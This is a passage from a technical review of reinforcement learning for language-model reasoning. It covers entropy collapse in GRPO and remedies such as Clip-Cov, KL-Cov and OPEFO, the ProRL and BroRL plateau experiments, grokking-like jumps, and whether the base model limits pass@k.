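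Taken literally, the formula also implies that raising entropy lowers the score. A remedy that keeps entropy high and improves the score must therefore move the run to a different entropy-score curve. Cui and colleagues don't claim the formula is universal, and they note that studies with other models or with data the policy didn't generate found different entropy patterns.

### Why rewarding likely answers lowers entropy

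A language model gives each possible next token a number called a *logit*, and the token's probability is proportional to the exponential of its logit. In the simplest kind of policy, training changes an option's logit in proportion to the option's probability times its advantage.

Suppose a model chooses between three approaches to a problem. A and B lead to the right answer and C doesn't. The average reward is 0.8, so A and B each have an advantage of +0.2 and C has −0.8, leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. With a learning rate of 1, one step has this effect:

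| Approach | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (right) | 60% | +0.12 | 64.1% |
| B (right) | 20% | +0.04 | 19.7% |
| C (wrong) | 20% | −0.16 | 16.2% |

B becomes less likely even though it is correct. It has the same advantage as A, but the policy chooses A three times as often, so A's logit rises three times as much. Entropy falls from 0.95 to 0.90. If this continues, the model will almost always use A. That is fine for this problem, but the model may then be unlikely to try B on a harder problem where only B works.

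Cui and colleagues derive the general rule for this kind of policy. To a first approximation, one step changes entropy by

−η × Cov(log π, π × A)

where η is the learning rate, π is an option's probability and A is its advantage. The covariance is positive when the more probable options also tend to have the higher values of π × A. Rewarding a likely option or penalizing an unlikely one usually lowers entropy. Rewarding an unlikely option or penalizing a likely one usually raises it. A model that is already fairly good puts most of its probability on right answers, so the updates that lower entropy tend to win.

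In a GRPO run with Qwen2.5-7B, the covariance stayed positive throughout training and followed the same pattern as the fall in entropy. It was larger for problems that the model solved more often, which suggests that easy problems reduce entropy faster.

### Clipping limits and covariance methods

GRPO's clipping also makes it harder for rare tokens to become more likely. With the usual limit of 0.2, a token with a probability of 60% can rise to 72% in one batch, but one at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. *Clip-higher*, part of the DAPO recipe, raises the upper limit to 0.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.2.

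Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, found that tokens clipped at the upper limit tended to be ones whose updates would raise entropy. A higher limit allows more of these updates, but it has no effect when the optimizer makes only one update per batch, because the old and new probabilities are still equal at that point.

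Cui and colleagues instead restrain the tokens that lower entropy most. They score each token by subtracting the batch averages from its log-probability and advantage, then multiplying the two results. At the first step of training Qwen2.5-7B, the top 0.02% of tokens had an average score of 5.65, compared with 0.003 for all tokens. Their *Clip-Cov* method randomly selects high-scoring tokens, about one in every 5,000 tokens overall, and leaves them out of the update. *KL-Cov* applies a KL penalty to the highest-scoring tokens, so that their probabilities change less.

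| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, average of seven tests | Qwen2.5-32B, average of seven tests | Qwen2.5-32B, 2025 AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 | 16.2 |
| Clip-higher | 38.8 | 47.2 | 22.3 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 | 22.7 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 | 30.8 |

These averages are the paper's own and differ by up to 1.3 points from plain means of its seven scores, but both covariance methods are ahead by either measure. When entropy in the GRPO run had flattened out, entropy under KL-Cov was more than ten times higher. The runs used the same model and tests, so neither can explain why the GRPO run levelled off where it did.

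However, Cui and colleagues saw no relationship between the level at which they held entropy and the final score. They also added an *entropy bonus*, a term in the objective that rewards varied choices. Small bonuses hardly changed entropy, and a large one made it increase uncontrollably. An intermediate bonus kept entropy stable but did not improve on the other runs.

Verma reports mixed results with Clip-Cov. A run without it kept its entropy, but its accuracy fluctuated. A run with it did well early on, but its answers later became very short.

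### Skywork's comparison of settings

The effect of these remedies depends heavily on the rest of the training setup. In *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared settings on a 7B model that DeepSeek had already trained to imitate R1's long solutions. They tested it on two years of AIME problems and LiveCodeBench.

| Setting | Entropy | Test scores |
|---|---|---|
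| One update per batch | Declined gradually | Rose slowly but ended highest |
| Two or four updates per batch | Fell quickly to a very low level | Stopped improving consistently |
| Four updates, upper clipping limit of 0.25 or 0.265 | Declined more slowly | Better than with 0.2 |
| Four updates, upper clipping limit of 0.28 | Rose sharply | No better than with 0.2 |
| Four updates, adjustable entropy bonus | Did not collapse, but was unstable | Better than without the bonus |

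The runs in the first two rows differ in how fresh the rollouts are. After the first update on a set of rollouts, the remaining rollouts come from an older version of the policy. He et al. checked whether smaller batches per update could explain the difference. Runs with equally small batches but only one update per set of rollouts did not collapse, so He et al. attributed the collapse to the outdated rollouts.

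Larger groups and larger batches made little difference to entropy, although they improved test scores when the team had more compute. Sampling temperature, which controls how random the rollouts are, mattered more. At a temperature of 0.6, entropy either started very low or fell to nearly zero within about 100 steps, and learning later stagnated. Training at 1.0 gave better results when both models were tested at 0.6.

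A fixed entropy bonus was hard to tune. Of five sizes compared, the smallest failed to stop the collapse, and the other four eventually made entropy rise sharply until the model broke down. The same bonus made entropy rise on one set of mathematics problems and fall on another. The Skywork team therefore used a bonus that adjusted automatically, growing when entropy was below a target of 0.2 and shrinking when it was above. They don't recommend this for runs with many updates per batch, where entropy remained unstable.

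### Runs that stalled with plenty of entropy

Training can plateau even when entropy does not collapse. In *Quantile Advantage Estimation*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B-Base with the DAPO recipe. Clip-higher kept entropy from collapsing, but the score still levelled off. Entropy spiked between steps 10 and 80 and stayed high and erratic after step 100.

Early in training, the model's uncertain choices often involved words such as "wait" and "perhaps", which can mark a change of approach. By step 80, they mostly involved words such as "so" and "let", which open routine steps. Average entropy doesn't separate these two kinds of choice, so it can be high even when a model follows a rigid template.

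Wu and colleagues traced most of the rise in entropy to rollouts with negative advantages. If only 2 of 16 rollouts are correct, GRPO lowers the probability of the other 14. If those wrong answers were likely, their probability spreads over many alternatives, most of which may be no better. They propose replacing the group's average reward with a quantile, which is always 0 or 1 for right-or-wrong rewards. With the quantile parameter set to 0.4, the model learns only from correct rollouts on problems it solves up to 60% of the time, and only from wrong rollouts on easier problems. This stabilized entropy, and scores rose beyond the earlier plateau.

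Changing only the upper clipping limit did not remove the late plateau, but the model scored 40.6% on the 2024 AIME with a limit of 0.26, compared with 32.3% with a limit of 0.20.

Too much entropy can also reduce the range of problems a model can solve. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, an entropy bonus made entropy grow uncontrollably after about 400 steps. The resulting model solved 50.1% of the 2024 AIME problems at least once in 32 attempts, compared with 59.8% for ordinary GRPO, whose entropy had collapsed. The range of problems a model solves across many attempts should therefore be measured separately from its entropy.

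### Gains from lowering entropy, and the dispute over causation

Some methods improve scores by deliberately lowering entropy. Agarwal and colleagues made low entropy the training objective and reported substantial gains even without checking answers (cited in Chen, Li and colleagues, *Exploration vs Exploitation*, 2025).

This can work because a model's most common answer is often right. Suppose a model chooses between one right and one wrong answer and is right 60% of the time. If training makes it always give its most common answer, pass@1 rises to 100%. On a problem where it is right 30% of the time, the same training reduces pass@1 to zero. The average score rises if problems of the first kind are common enough, even though the model has learned no new mathematics.

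In their December 2025 paper, Chen and colleagues also test the causal claim by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards chosen by coin flip, which carry no information about correctness. On MATH500, a set of 500 problems, the model's score sometimes declined when clipping was used and entropy fell, and it often improved when clipping was removed and entropy rose. With harder training problems, falling entropy brought little improvement. They conclude that entropy and performance have no deterministic causal relationship.

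Their results also show that the covariance formula is incomplete. Random rewards are unrelated to an answer's probability, so the formula predicts no average change in entropy, yet entropy changed in both sets of runs. The formula leaves out clipping and smaller second-order effects. In Chen and colleagues' more complete calculation, unclipped training on a choice between two options lowers entropy on average if the more likely option's probability is below about 82%, and raises entropy if that probability is higher.

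These experiments show that a score need not rise or fall with entropy. They are weaker evidence about ordinary RL, where a low-entropy model may miss solutions that an accurate reward would have reinforced. A coin-flip reward can't selectively reinforce good solutions, however many the model tries. Qwen2.5-Math may also have seen some MATH500 problems before RL, a concern that Chen and colleagues discuss.

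### Entropy as a balance of opposing updates

Xu and colleagues describe entropy as the running total of updates that raise it and updates that lower it. For the options a at one point in an output, they estimate the change in entropy as

ΔH = −η × average of [A × (1 − π(a))² × (log π(a) + H)]

The last bracket is positive for options that are likely relative to the current distribution and negative for unlikely ones. Its sign, combined with that of the advantage, gives the same four cases as the covariance rule. Because of the factor (1 − π(a))², updates to near-certain tokens have very little effect.

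In GRPO runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, updates that lowered entropy clearly outweighed those that raised it during the first 50 steps, and entropy fell from about 0.25 to nearly zero. The proposed method, OPEFO, rescales both kinds of update so that they cancel. For example, if the lowering updates total 3 units and the raising updates total 1, OPEFO halves the lowering updates and multiplies the raising updates by 1.5, so each total becomes 1.5.

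| Method | Entropy during training | Average of six tests, Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, eight updates per batch | Collapsed | 45.5 |
| GRPO, one update per batch | Collapsed | 50.1 |
| Entropy bonus | Exploded late | 47.8 |
| Clip-higher | Higher but unsteady | 49.8 |
| OPEFO | Stable | 52.4 |

OPEFO scored higher than ordinary GRPO, and had the highest score overall. Training with one update per batch achieved two thirds of that lead over ordinary GRPO, even though entropy still collapsed. In the Skywork experiments, one update per batch had prevented collapse. The two sets of experiments used different starting models and learning rates, so the number of updates doesn't determine entropy on its own.

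The remaining lead of 2.3 points is less certain. Xu and colleagues chose each method's best checkpoint by its average on the same six tests, which can inflate scores. Their comparison of OPEFO's components also lists one-update GRPO at 45.5, with results on every test identical to those of eight-update GRPO in the main comparison. If the correct figure for one-update GRPO is 50.1, fixed rescaling did not improve on it, and rescaling only one side improved on it by less than a point.

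The two GRPO runs had the highest training rewards of all the methods and the lowest entropy. A team that watched only the training reward would have preferred them to OPEFO.

### What an entropy log can show

Low entropy with a flat held-out score suggests that the model has stopped exploring. It doesn't establish why the score is flat, because a model that has mastered its task will also have low entropy. Low entropy also doesn't mean that the model is right. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that models with more severe entropy collapse were also worse calibrated, meaning that their confidence matched their accuracy less closely.

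If the score is flat but entropy is high, collapse is an unlikely explanation, though the variety may still be useless. Reading the tokens where the model is most uncertain can show whether it is choosing between different approaches or only different wordings.

To check whether a lack of exploration is the problem, a team can continue training two copies of the checkpoint where the score stopped improving, changing only one setting in the second copy, such as the sampling temperature or the upper clipping limit. The team then tests both copies on the same held-out problems at the same temperature. If entropy rises in the second copy and its held-out score then overtakes the first copy's, a lack of exploration was probably holding the run back.

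Most of the experiments above applied their remedies from the start of training, so they show that preventing collapse can help, but not that a stalled model can recover. If entropy rises in the second copy but the score doesn't, the change may have added the wrong kind of variety, or the flat score may be due to the reward, the problems used for training, or the test.

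## ProRL and BroRL: a plateau and the attempt to end it

In October 2025, researchers at NVIDIA reported a test of this kind. They took a 1.5-billion-parameter model whose scores had levelled off after 3,000 steps of RL and continued training it in two separate runs. One run kept using ProRL (Prolonged Reinforcement Learning), with 16 rollouts per problem. The other switched to BroRL (Broadened Reinforcement Learning), with 512. BroRL scored higher, but its lead in mathematics was under one point at similar training time.

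### How ProRL kept a run going

*Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) describes eight successive training runs that took about 16,000 GPU-hours in total. The first run started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1's solutions. The model trained on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, all with verifiable rewards. The team used a high upper clipping limit (0.4) and a high sampling temperature (1.2) to keep the rollouts varied.

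ProRL also keeps a small KL penalty. As the policy moves away from the reference model, the penalty can grow until it cancels most of the benefit of further learning. ProRL therefore periodically replaces the reference model with a copy of the current policy, which resets the penalty to zero.

Repeatedly resetting the reference loosens the penalty in stages. The discussion of reward models introduced the factor exp(u/β), where u is an answer's reward and β is the strength of the penalty. If training reaches the optimal policy, the reference is reset to that policy, and training then reaches the new optimum, the combined factor is exp(2u/β), the same as with a penalty half as strong. ProRL's penalty was so weak (β = 0.0001) that its runs stopped far short of any such optimum, so the formula gives only the direction of the effect.

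Towards the end of the first run, validation scores became unstable and fell. When the researchers extended the run, the model's score on Codeforces, a set of programming-contest problems, dropped sharply. When they reset the reference and continued with the same settings, validation scores rose again. The model could evidently still improve, but the cause of the decline is unclear because the reset also cleared the optimizer's running averages of past gradients. NVIDIA's *Scaling LLM Reinforcement Learning with Prolonged Training Using ProRL v2* describes a later version of the recipe that kept those averages and reset only the reference, every 200 to 500 steps or when validation stalled. Scores still improved, so clearing the averages is probably not essential.

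Validation scores began to level off again in the fifth run. The team again made several changes at once, doubling the rollouts per problem from 16 to 32 and making two more resets, and scores resumed their rise.

Over all eight runs, average scores rose by 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in code and 54.8 on logic puzzles. Part of the gain on puzzles came from formatting. The starting model put its answers in the wrong kind of brackets, so it scored badly even on simple arithmetic.

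### Had the model levelled off at 3,000 steps?

*BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) treats the 3,000-step checkpoint as having plateaued, but in its post on ProRL v2, NVIDIA described the model as still training and still gaining accuracy. NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* adds scores for a 2,000-step model, so readers can compare rates of improvement. Reasoning Gym is a collection of automatically generated puzzles.

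| ProRL steps | Mathematics, points per 100 steps | Code | Reasoning Gym |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 to 3,000 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| 3,000 to 3,225 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| 3,225 to 3,535 | −0.02 | 0.15 | −0.21 |

None of the three scores slowed down at 3,000 steps. The mathematics score stopped rising after step 3,225, while the code score rose throughout. The comparison is rough because the 2,000-step model came from an earlier version of the recipe. At step 3,000, the team also raised the output limit from about 8,000 to 16,000 tokens in both continuations, which may have produced some of the later gains.

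The evidence for a plateau therefore comes mainly from the last 310 steps. Over those steps, the mathematics average fell by 0.06 points, which is noise. The Reasoning Gym average fell by 0.65 points, almost entirely because of the algorithmic puzzles category. Scores rose in seven of Reasoning Gym's eleven categories.

### The probability-mass argument

Liu and colleagues give a theoretical reason why 16 rollouts might be too few. They analyze a single update, which they call the one-step assumption, and a single choice of token, where every possible token is either correct or incorrect. The policy samples N tokens. Sampled correct tokens receive a reward Rc of zero or more, sampled incorrect tokens receive a reward Rw of zero or less, and unsampled tokens receive nothing.

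Let Q+ be the total probability of all correct tokens and Q− that of all incorrect ones. To a first approximation, the update changes Q+ by

(η/N) × [(Rc − S) × Q− × A + (S − Rw) × Q+ × B + S × (Q+ × U− − Q− × U+)]

Here η is the learning rate. A is the sum of the squared probabilities of the sampled correct tokens, and B is the same sum for the sampled incorrect ones. U+ and U− are the same sums for the unsampled correct and incorrect tokens. S is the sum of reward times probability over the sampled tokens.

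The part with A comes from making sampled correct tokens more likely, which takes probability from incorrect ones. The part with B comes from making sampled incorrect tokens less likely, which frees probability for correct ones. Neither part can be negative. The last part comes from the tokens the policy did not sample, and it can have either sign. If S is positive, the update lowers the logits of all unsampled tokens, including correct ones.

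Suppose one correct token has a probability of 10%, another correct token has 50%, and 40 incorrect tokens have 1% each. The policy samples only the 10% token and receives a reward of 1. Before multiplication by η/N, the part with A is +0.0036, the part with B is zero, and the unsampled part is −0.0098, for a total of −0.0062. The probability of a correct choice therefore falls even though the only sample was correct, because the 50% token loses more probability than the 10% token gains.

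More rollouts make such omissions rarer. A token with probability p contributes p² × (1 − p)^N to the unsampled sums on average, because (1 − p)^N is the chance of missing it in every draw. The policy misses a token with 1% probability 85% of the time with 16 draws, but only 0.6% of the time with 512. Over the same increase in draws, the most that any token can contribute on average falls about 900-fold. As N grows, the harmful part shrinks towards zero and the two helpful ones remain.

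Liu and colleagues checked this in a simulation with 128,000 tokens, of which 10,000 were correct. Taking more samples per step raised the total probability of correct tokens faster, and with very many samples no correct token lost probability. But they compared the runs after equal numbers of steps, and a step with 512 samples uses 32 times as many as a step with 16, so the simulation doesn't show that taking more samples per step is the better use of a fixed budget.

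The argument is also hard to apply to whole solutions. Once two rollouts differ, they continue from different texts, so at most positions the policy has drawn only one token, however many rollouts it generates. In addition, Liu and colleagues point out that the harmful part vanishes when S is close to zero. GRPO and similar methods subtract the group's average reward, which tends to bring S close to zero even in small groups.

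A simpler explanation is that larger groups less often have zero reward variance. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of 16 rollouts has a 15% chance of containing both successes and failures, while a group of 512 has a more than 99% chance. In the actual runs, the share of rollouts that survived dynamic sampling rose from 41% to 62%. BroRL may have worked mainly because larger groups let the model learn from problems it rarely solved.

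### The two continuations compared

Both continuations used 64 H100 GPUs. The last row comes from NVIDIA's post, and the others from the paper.

| Continuation from step 3,000 | Extra steps | Hours | Mathematics | Code | Reasoning Gym |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| ProRL | 225 | 56.3 | 62.08 | 52.26 | 62.10 |
| ProRL | 535 | 133.8 | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| BroRL | 107 | 98.1 | 62.62 | 53.31 | 62.71 |
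| BroRL | 134 | 122.8 | 62.85 | 53.48 | 62.82 |
| BroRL | 191 | 173.8 | 63.03 | 54.20 | 63.09 |
| BroRL | 419 | 393.9 | 63.66 | 56.64 | 63.40 |

The fairest comparison is between ProRL at 133.8 hours of training and BroRL at 122.8. BroRL scored higher by 0.83 points in mathematics, 0.74 in code and 1.37 on Reasoning Gym. Although the training times were similar, BroRL had generated 14.1 million rollouts and ProRL 10.4 million, because generating many rollouts for the same problem uses the GPUs more efficiently.

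The table has no ProRL run of similar length to compare with the last two BroRL rows. The longest BroRL run took about 25,200 GPU-hours, more than the eight early ProRL runs combined.

BroRL differed from ProRL in batch size as well as in rollouts per problem. ProRL trained on 512 problems per step and BroRL on 128, so a ProRL batch contained 8,192 rollouts and a BroRL batch 65,536. The researchers also raised the learning rate to suit the larger batch. Larger batches alone raised the ceiling in the ScaleRL experiments, so they could explain some or all of BroRL's lead. A third continuation, with 16 rollouts for each of 4,096 problems, would have matched BroRL's batch size and separated the effect of larger batches from that of more rollouts per problem.

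### How strong the evidence is

The mathematics score is an equally weighted average of six tests. In the time-matched comparison, BroRL led by 3.33 points on the 2024 AIME, 1.17 on Minerva and 1.10 on OlympiadBench, and trailed slightly on the other three. The 2024 AIME accounts for two thirds of the lead in the average. That test has 30 problems with 16 attempts at each, so 3.33 points means 16 more correct attempts out of 480, the same as solving one extra problem on all 16 attempts.

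Under the assumptions used earlier for 30 problems and 16 attempts, such a difference has a standard error of at least 2.6 points. The errors on the 2024 and 2025 AIME together give the lead in the six-test average a standard error of at least 0.6 points. BroRL's lead of 0.83 points is at most 1.4 times that, so the mathematics scores alone can't establish that BroRL was better.

Liu and colleagues also ran a paired t-test on more than 10,000 problems from all their benchmarks. BroRL led by 0.33 points on average, which was 4.8 times the standard error. This is strong evidence that the BroRL checkpoint was slightly better than the other. The lead is oddly small, since BroRL led by more than that in each of the three domains above. The test must have included other problems or checkpoints, or scored answers differently.

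Liu and colleagues report only one training run per recipe, so their results can't show how much the outcome would vary with a different random seed. Adding more test problems would not change this. In the ScaleRL experiments, three runs of an identical recipe gave fitted ceilings that varied by up to 1.5 points. Those experiments used a different model and test, but the variation is larger than BroRL's time-matched lead in any domain.

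The other domains strengthen the case, especially code. BroRL led on all four coding benchmarks in the time-matched comparison, and its average rose at every later checkpoint. ProRL's code score was rising too, by 0.74 points in 133.8 hours. At that pace, it would have reached about 54.2 after 393.9 hours, compared with BroRL's 56.6. On Reasoning Gym, BroRL led in nine of the eleven categories, though using ProRL's better checkpoint, at 225 steps, cuts that lead by about half.

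Longer answers don't explain the gains. According to NVIDIA, the longest BroRL run used about 700 fewer tokens per answer than ProRL in both mathematics and code.

BroRL probably improved a model that was gaining little from its old recipe, most clearly in code. It is much less certain that the number of rollouts caused the improvement, or that 512 is a good number. The researchers tried only 16 and 512 rollouts, and on some benchmarks neither recipe brought consistent gains.

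### Flat stretches that end in a jump

Some runs stay flat near zero for hundreds of steps and then improve rapidly without any further change. Sun, Cao and colleagues produced this pattern in *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), using puzzles based on Manufactoria, a game about sorting robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a small programming language for the solutions, so the model could not have seen one before. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts at each.

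Ordinary GRPO made no progress because every rollout failed, so every group had zero reward variance. Sun and colleagues then rewarded each program for the share of tests it passed. That reward levelled off after about 100 steps, with fewer than 0.01% of programs passing every test. They then switched back to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then jumped to nearly 100%.

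They call this *grokking*, meaning sudden improvement after a long period without any. Running 450 steps took them more than a day on 16 GPUs, and a team watching the usual chart would have had little reason to wait.

A simple calculation shows why the flat part can be so long. Suppose a policy succeeds with probability p and otherwise fails. With GRPO's advantage and very large groups, the log-odds of success grow at a rate proportional to sqrt(p(1 − p)), so growth is very slow when p is tiny. Going from 0.1% to 1% then takes about eight times as long as going from 10% to 50%. On an ordinary chart, the first stage looks like no progress, which makes the later rise look like a breakthrough. With groups of 16, the first stage takes even longer because most groups contain no successes.

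The number of successes can show progress before the average does. Sun and colleagues used 768 rollouts per step, or 38,400 over 50 steps. A success rate of 0.1% would give about 38 successes over those steps, and a rate of 1% would give 384. A logarithmic plot of these counts would show the tenfold improvement, which is hard to see on a chart from 0 to 100%.

The same pattern appeared with a 14-billion-parameter model from another family, and in a bouncing-ball simulation task, where success jumped to about 70% near step 200. But on a harder family of Manufactoria puzzles, partial credit rose slightly and then stalled, and the model never produced a complete solution, so a long flat stretch doesn't mean a jump is coming.

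Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, trace such plateaus to gaps in the difficulty of the training problems. They analysed a one-layer transformer that must carry out a chain of operations and is rewarded only for the final result. If the training set contains chains of gradually increasing length, learning to solve one length makes the next solvable, and the reward climbs steadily. If the next length is many times longer, the reward stalls for a long time before it jumps. Similarly, in their multiplication experiments, when the training set skipped intermediate numbers of digits, the model made no progress on the longest problems for long periods, and in some runs it never did.

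### Changing the procedure to test a plateau

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, show how easily a failure of the training procedure can be mistaken for a limit of the model. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to find a path through a star-shaped graph with ten branches of ten nodes each. They tried four RL methods, including three designed for rare rewards. The model never succeeded with any of them, so it had no reward to learn from, even though two of the runs lasted about five times longer than the others.

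They then filled half of the training set with easier graphs, which had five branches of five nodes. The same model learned to solve the original task with ordinary RL. Anyone who had tried only the four methods could reasonably have concluded that the task was beyond a 1.5B model.

Training on easier problems helped only when it taught the skill that the harder problems require. When the easy graphs had only two branches, the model learned to check two branches and then answer, which fails when there are ten. When the easy paths had only two nodes, it learned to look up the answer without searching. In both cases the training reward levelled off near 0.5, because the model solved the easy half of the mixture and none of the hard half. Sun and colleagues found the same with Manufactoria. They compared two intermediate puzzle families of similar difficulty, and only the one that involved matching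 patterns, as the target puzzles do, led to success.

A plateau therefore shows the limit of the current training procedure. It becomes evidence about the model only as other procedures fail too, because each failed change rules out only that change, while a single success proves that the model could still improve. *RL Grokking Recipe*'s hardest puzzles may be beyond a 4B model, or they may need an intermediate step that nobody has tried.

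The training logs can help in deciding what to change. If no rollout ever succeeds, going from 16 rollouts to 512 will help only if the true success rate is at least around 0.1%, and easier related problems or partial credit are better choices. If some rollouts succeed but most groups contain only wrong answers, more rollouts per problem may be enough. If KL divergence has stopped growing under a penalty, resetting the reference policy is easy to try.

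As in the two-copy test for a lack of exploration, one copy has to continue the old recipe, here for the same number of GPU-hours as the copy with the change. Without it, a late jump that would have happened anyway would look like an effect of the change. When the expected gain is only about a point, each recipe also needs several runs with different random seeds.

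## One attempt against many: is the base model the limit?

Most training curves show pass@1, the success rate on a single attempt. RL can raise pass@1 by making occasional successes more reliable, or by enabling the model to solve problems it could never solve before. If RL could only do the first, the *base model* (here, the model that RL starts from) would set a limit on pass@1, which would have to level off as it neared that limit.

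Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that the base model does limit what current RL can achieve. They gave models up to 1,024 attempts per problem, before and after RL, and found that with enough attempts the base model solved more problems than the trained one. The paper was a best-paper runner-up at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference, but other researchers dispute what the result means.

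### Where the curves cross

Yue and colleagues mostly compared pairs of models that other teams had released. In mathematics, they compared Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters with versions trained with RL. They also tested two coding models and one that solves geometry problems from images. They gave both models in a pair the same prompts and sampled at a temperature of 0.6, with 128 attempts per problem on some mathematics benchmarks and 1,024 on others.

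The trained models were ahead at one attempt, but the base models overtook them somewhere between tens and hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science questions, the 32B base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Coding and visual problems showed the same pattern.

For example, this can happen on a two-problem test if training raises the success rate on problem A from 0.5 to 0.95 and lowers it on problem B from 0.02 to 0.

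| Attempts | Average pass@k before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.0% | 47.5% |
| 4 | 50.8% | 50.0% |
| 16 | 63.8% | 50.0% |
| 64 | 86.3% | 50.0% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50.0% |

The curves cross between three and four attempts. Problem B contributed only 1 of the original 26 points of pass@1, so the net rise of 21.5 points hides the loss of that point.

Results on individual problems are consistent with this. On the 2024 AIME, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On a sample of about 50 coding problems, the trained model failed to solve four that its starting model had solved, and solved one that its starting model had not.

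Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, on 2,000 competition problems, and held out 821 others.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Held-out problems, pass@1 | Held-out problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Held-out pass@1 made most of its gain in the first 150 steps and then nearly levelled off, while pass@256 kept falling. The total fall in pass@256 was 5.2 points, which is about 43 problems, or at least 2.2 standard errors. At step 150 there was little sign of this fall. In a comparison of six RL algorithms that included the 150-step model, three had a slightly higher held-out pass@256 than the base model, and all six beat it on MATH500. The loss seems to come more from continued training than from RL itself.

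The table also suggests that this plateau was not caused by a limit on which problems the base model could solve. After 450 steps, the trained model solved 28.3% of the held-out problems in one attempt, while the base model had solved 69.1% within 256 attempts. Even if the base model solved some of those by luck, there were still many problems that RL could have trained the model to solve reliably. Yue and colleagues found that this gap was more than 40 points for all six algorithms.

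### Why RL might stay within the base model's range

When every rollout in a problem's group is wrong, RL has no correct answer to reinforce. The expected share of such groups is 1 − pass@G, where G is the group size and pass@G is averaged over the training problems. Qwen2.5-7B solved 67.2% of its training problems within 256 attempts each, so with only eight rollouts per problem, at least about a third of the groups should have been entirely wrong at the start.

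Yue and colleagues contrast RL on language models with RL on game-playing programs. A program can learn Go from random legal moves, because random games still end in a win for someone. Random tokens almost never form a solution, so a language model needs earlier training to produce plausible attempts. Attempts far from what the base model would write are mostly nonsense and earn no reward.

This explains why RL might fail to help the model solve new problems, but not why the model stops solving some that the base model could. One likely reason is that training favours approaches that work on most problems over approaches that only a few problems need. Entropy collapse is part of the cause, but probably not all of it. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but remained below the base model's.

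They also checked whether the base model could have written the trained model's solutions. For two AIME problems, they measured the solutions' *perplexity*, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, under the base model. It was low, so the base model gave the tokens high probability on average. But perplexity can be low even when a solution depends on a step the base model would rarely take. If a 1,000-token solution depends on one token that the base model would choose once in 10,000 times, that token raises the perplexity by only 0.9%.

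DeepSeek had trained another copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B to imitate solutions by its much larger R1 model. This copy beat the base model at every number of attempts, so the size of the network was not the limit. Imitation can supply solutions that the smaller model would be very unlikely to sample on its own.

### Right answers from faulty reasoning

Many attempts also give a model many chances to be right by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have about a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts.

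Multiple-choice tests are worse because guesses add up over many attempts. On GPQA, random guessing among four options would score 25% with one attempt and 99% with 16. When Cheng and colleagues tested Qwen3-14B-Base on GPQA's hardest subset, it scored 91% with 16 attempts and 100% with 1,024, while the version trained on mathematics scored 84% and 97%. The base model may lead only because its answers vary more.

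Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and read solutions to the hardest problems that the models had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the 2024 AIME, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, leaving out one ambiguous case for the base model. So luck doesn't explain most of the base model's rare successes on these problems, though the samples are small.

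Judging whether a solution is sound is also harder than it looks. One of the two base-model solutions that the paper prints as correct adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then adds 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, so the final answer of 73 is right.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, propose a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the written reasoning, or chain of thought, are correct. They tested DAPO-Qwen-32B, one of the trained models that fell behind their base models in Yue and colleagues' experiments, and used an 8B DeepSeek model to judge the reasoning. By this measure, DAPO-Qwen-32B stayed ahead of its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

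They also give a theorem to explain why rewarding answers should improve reasoning. Suppose sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and faulty reasoning 10% of the time, and 20% of a model's attempts are sound. The average reward is 0.26. With GRPO and large groups, sound attempts have an average advantage of +1.46 and faulty ones −0.36, so training makes sound reasoning more common. But sound and faulty attempts that reach the right answer get the same advantage, +1.69, so the theorem holds only on average. It also requires groups with both right and wrong answers, and it doesn't show that RL can help a model solve problems it never solves.

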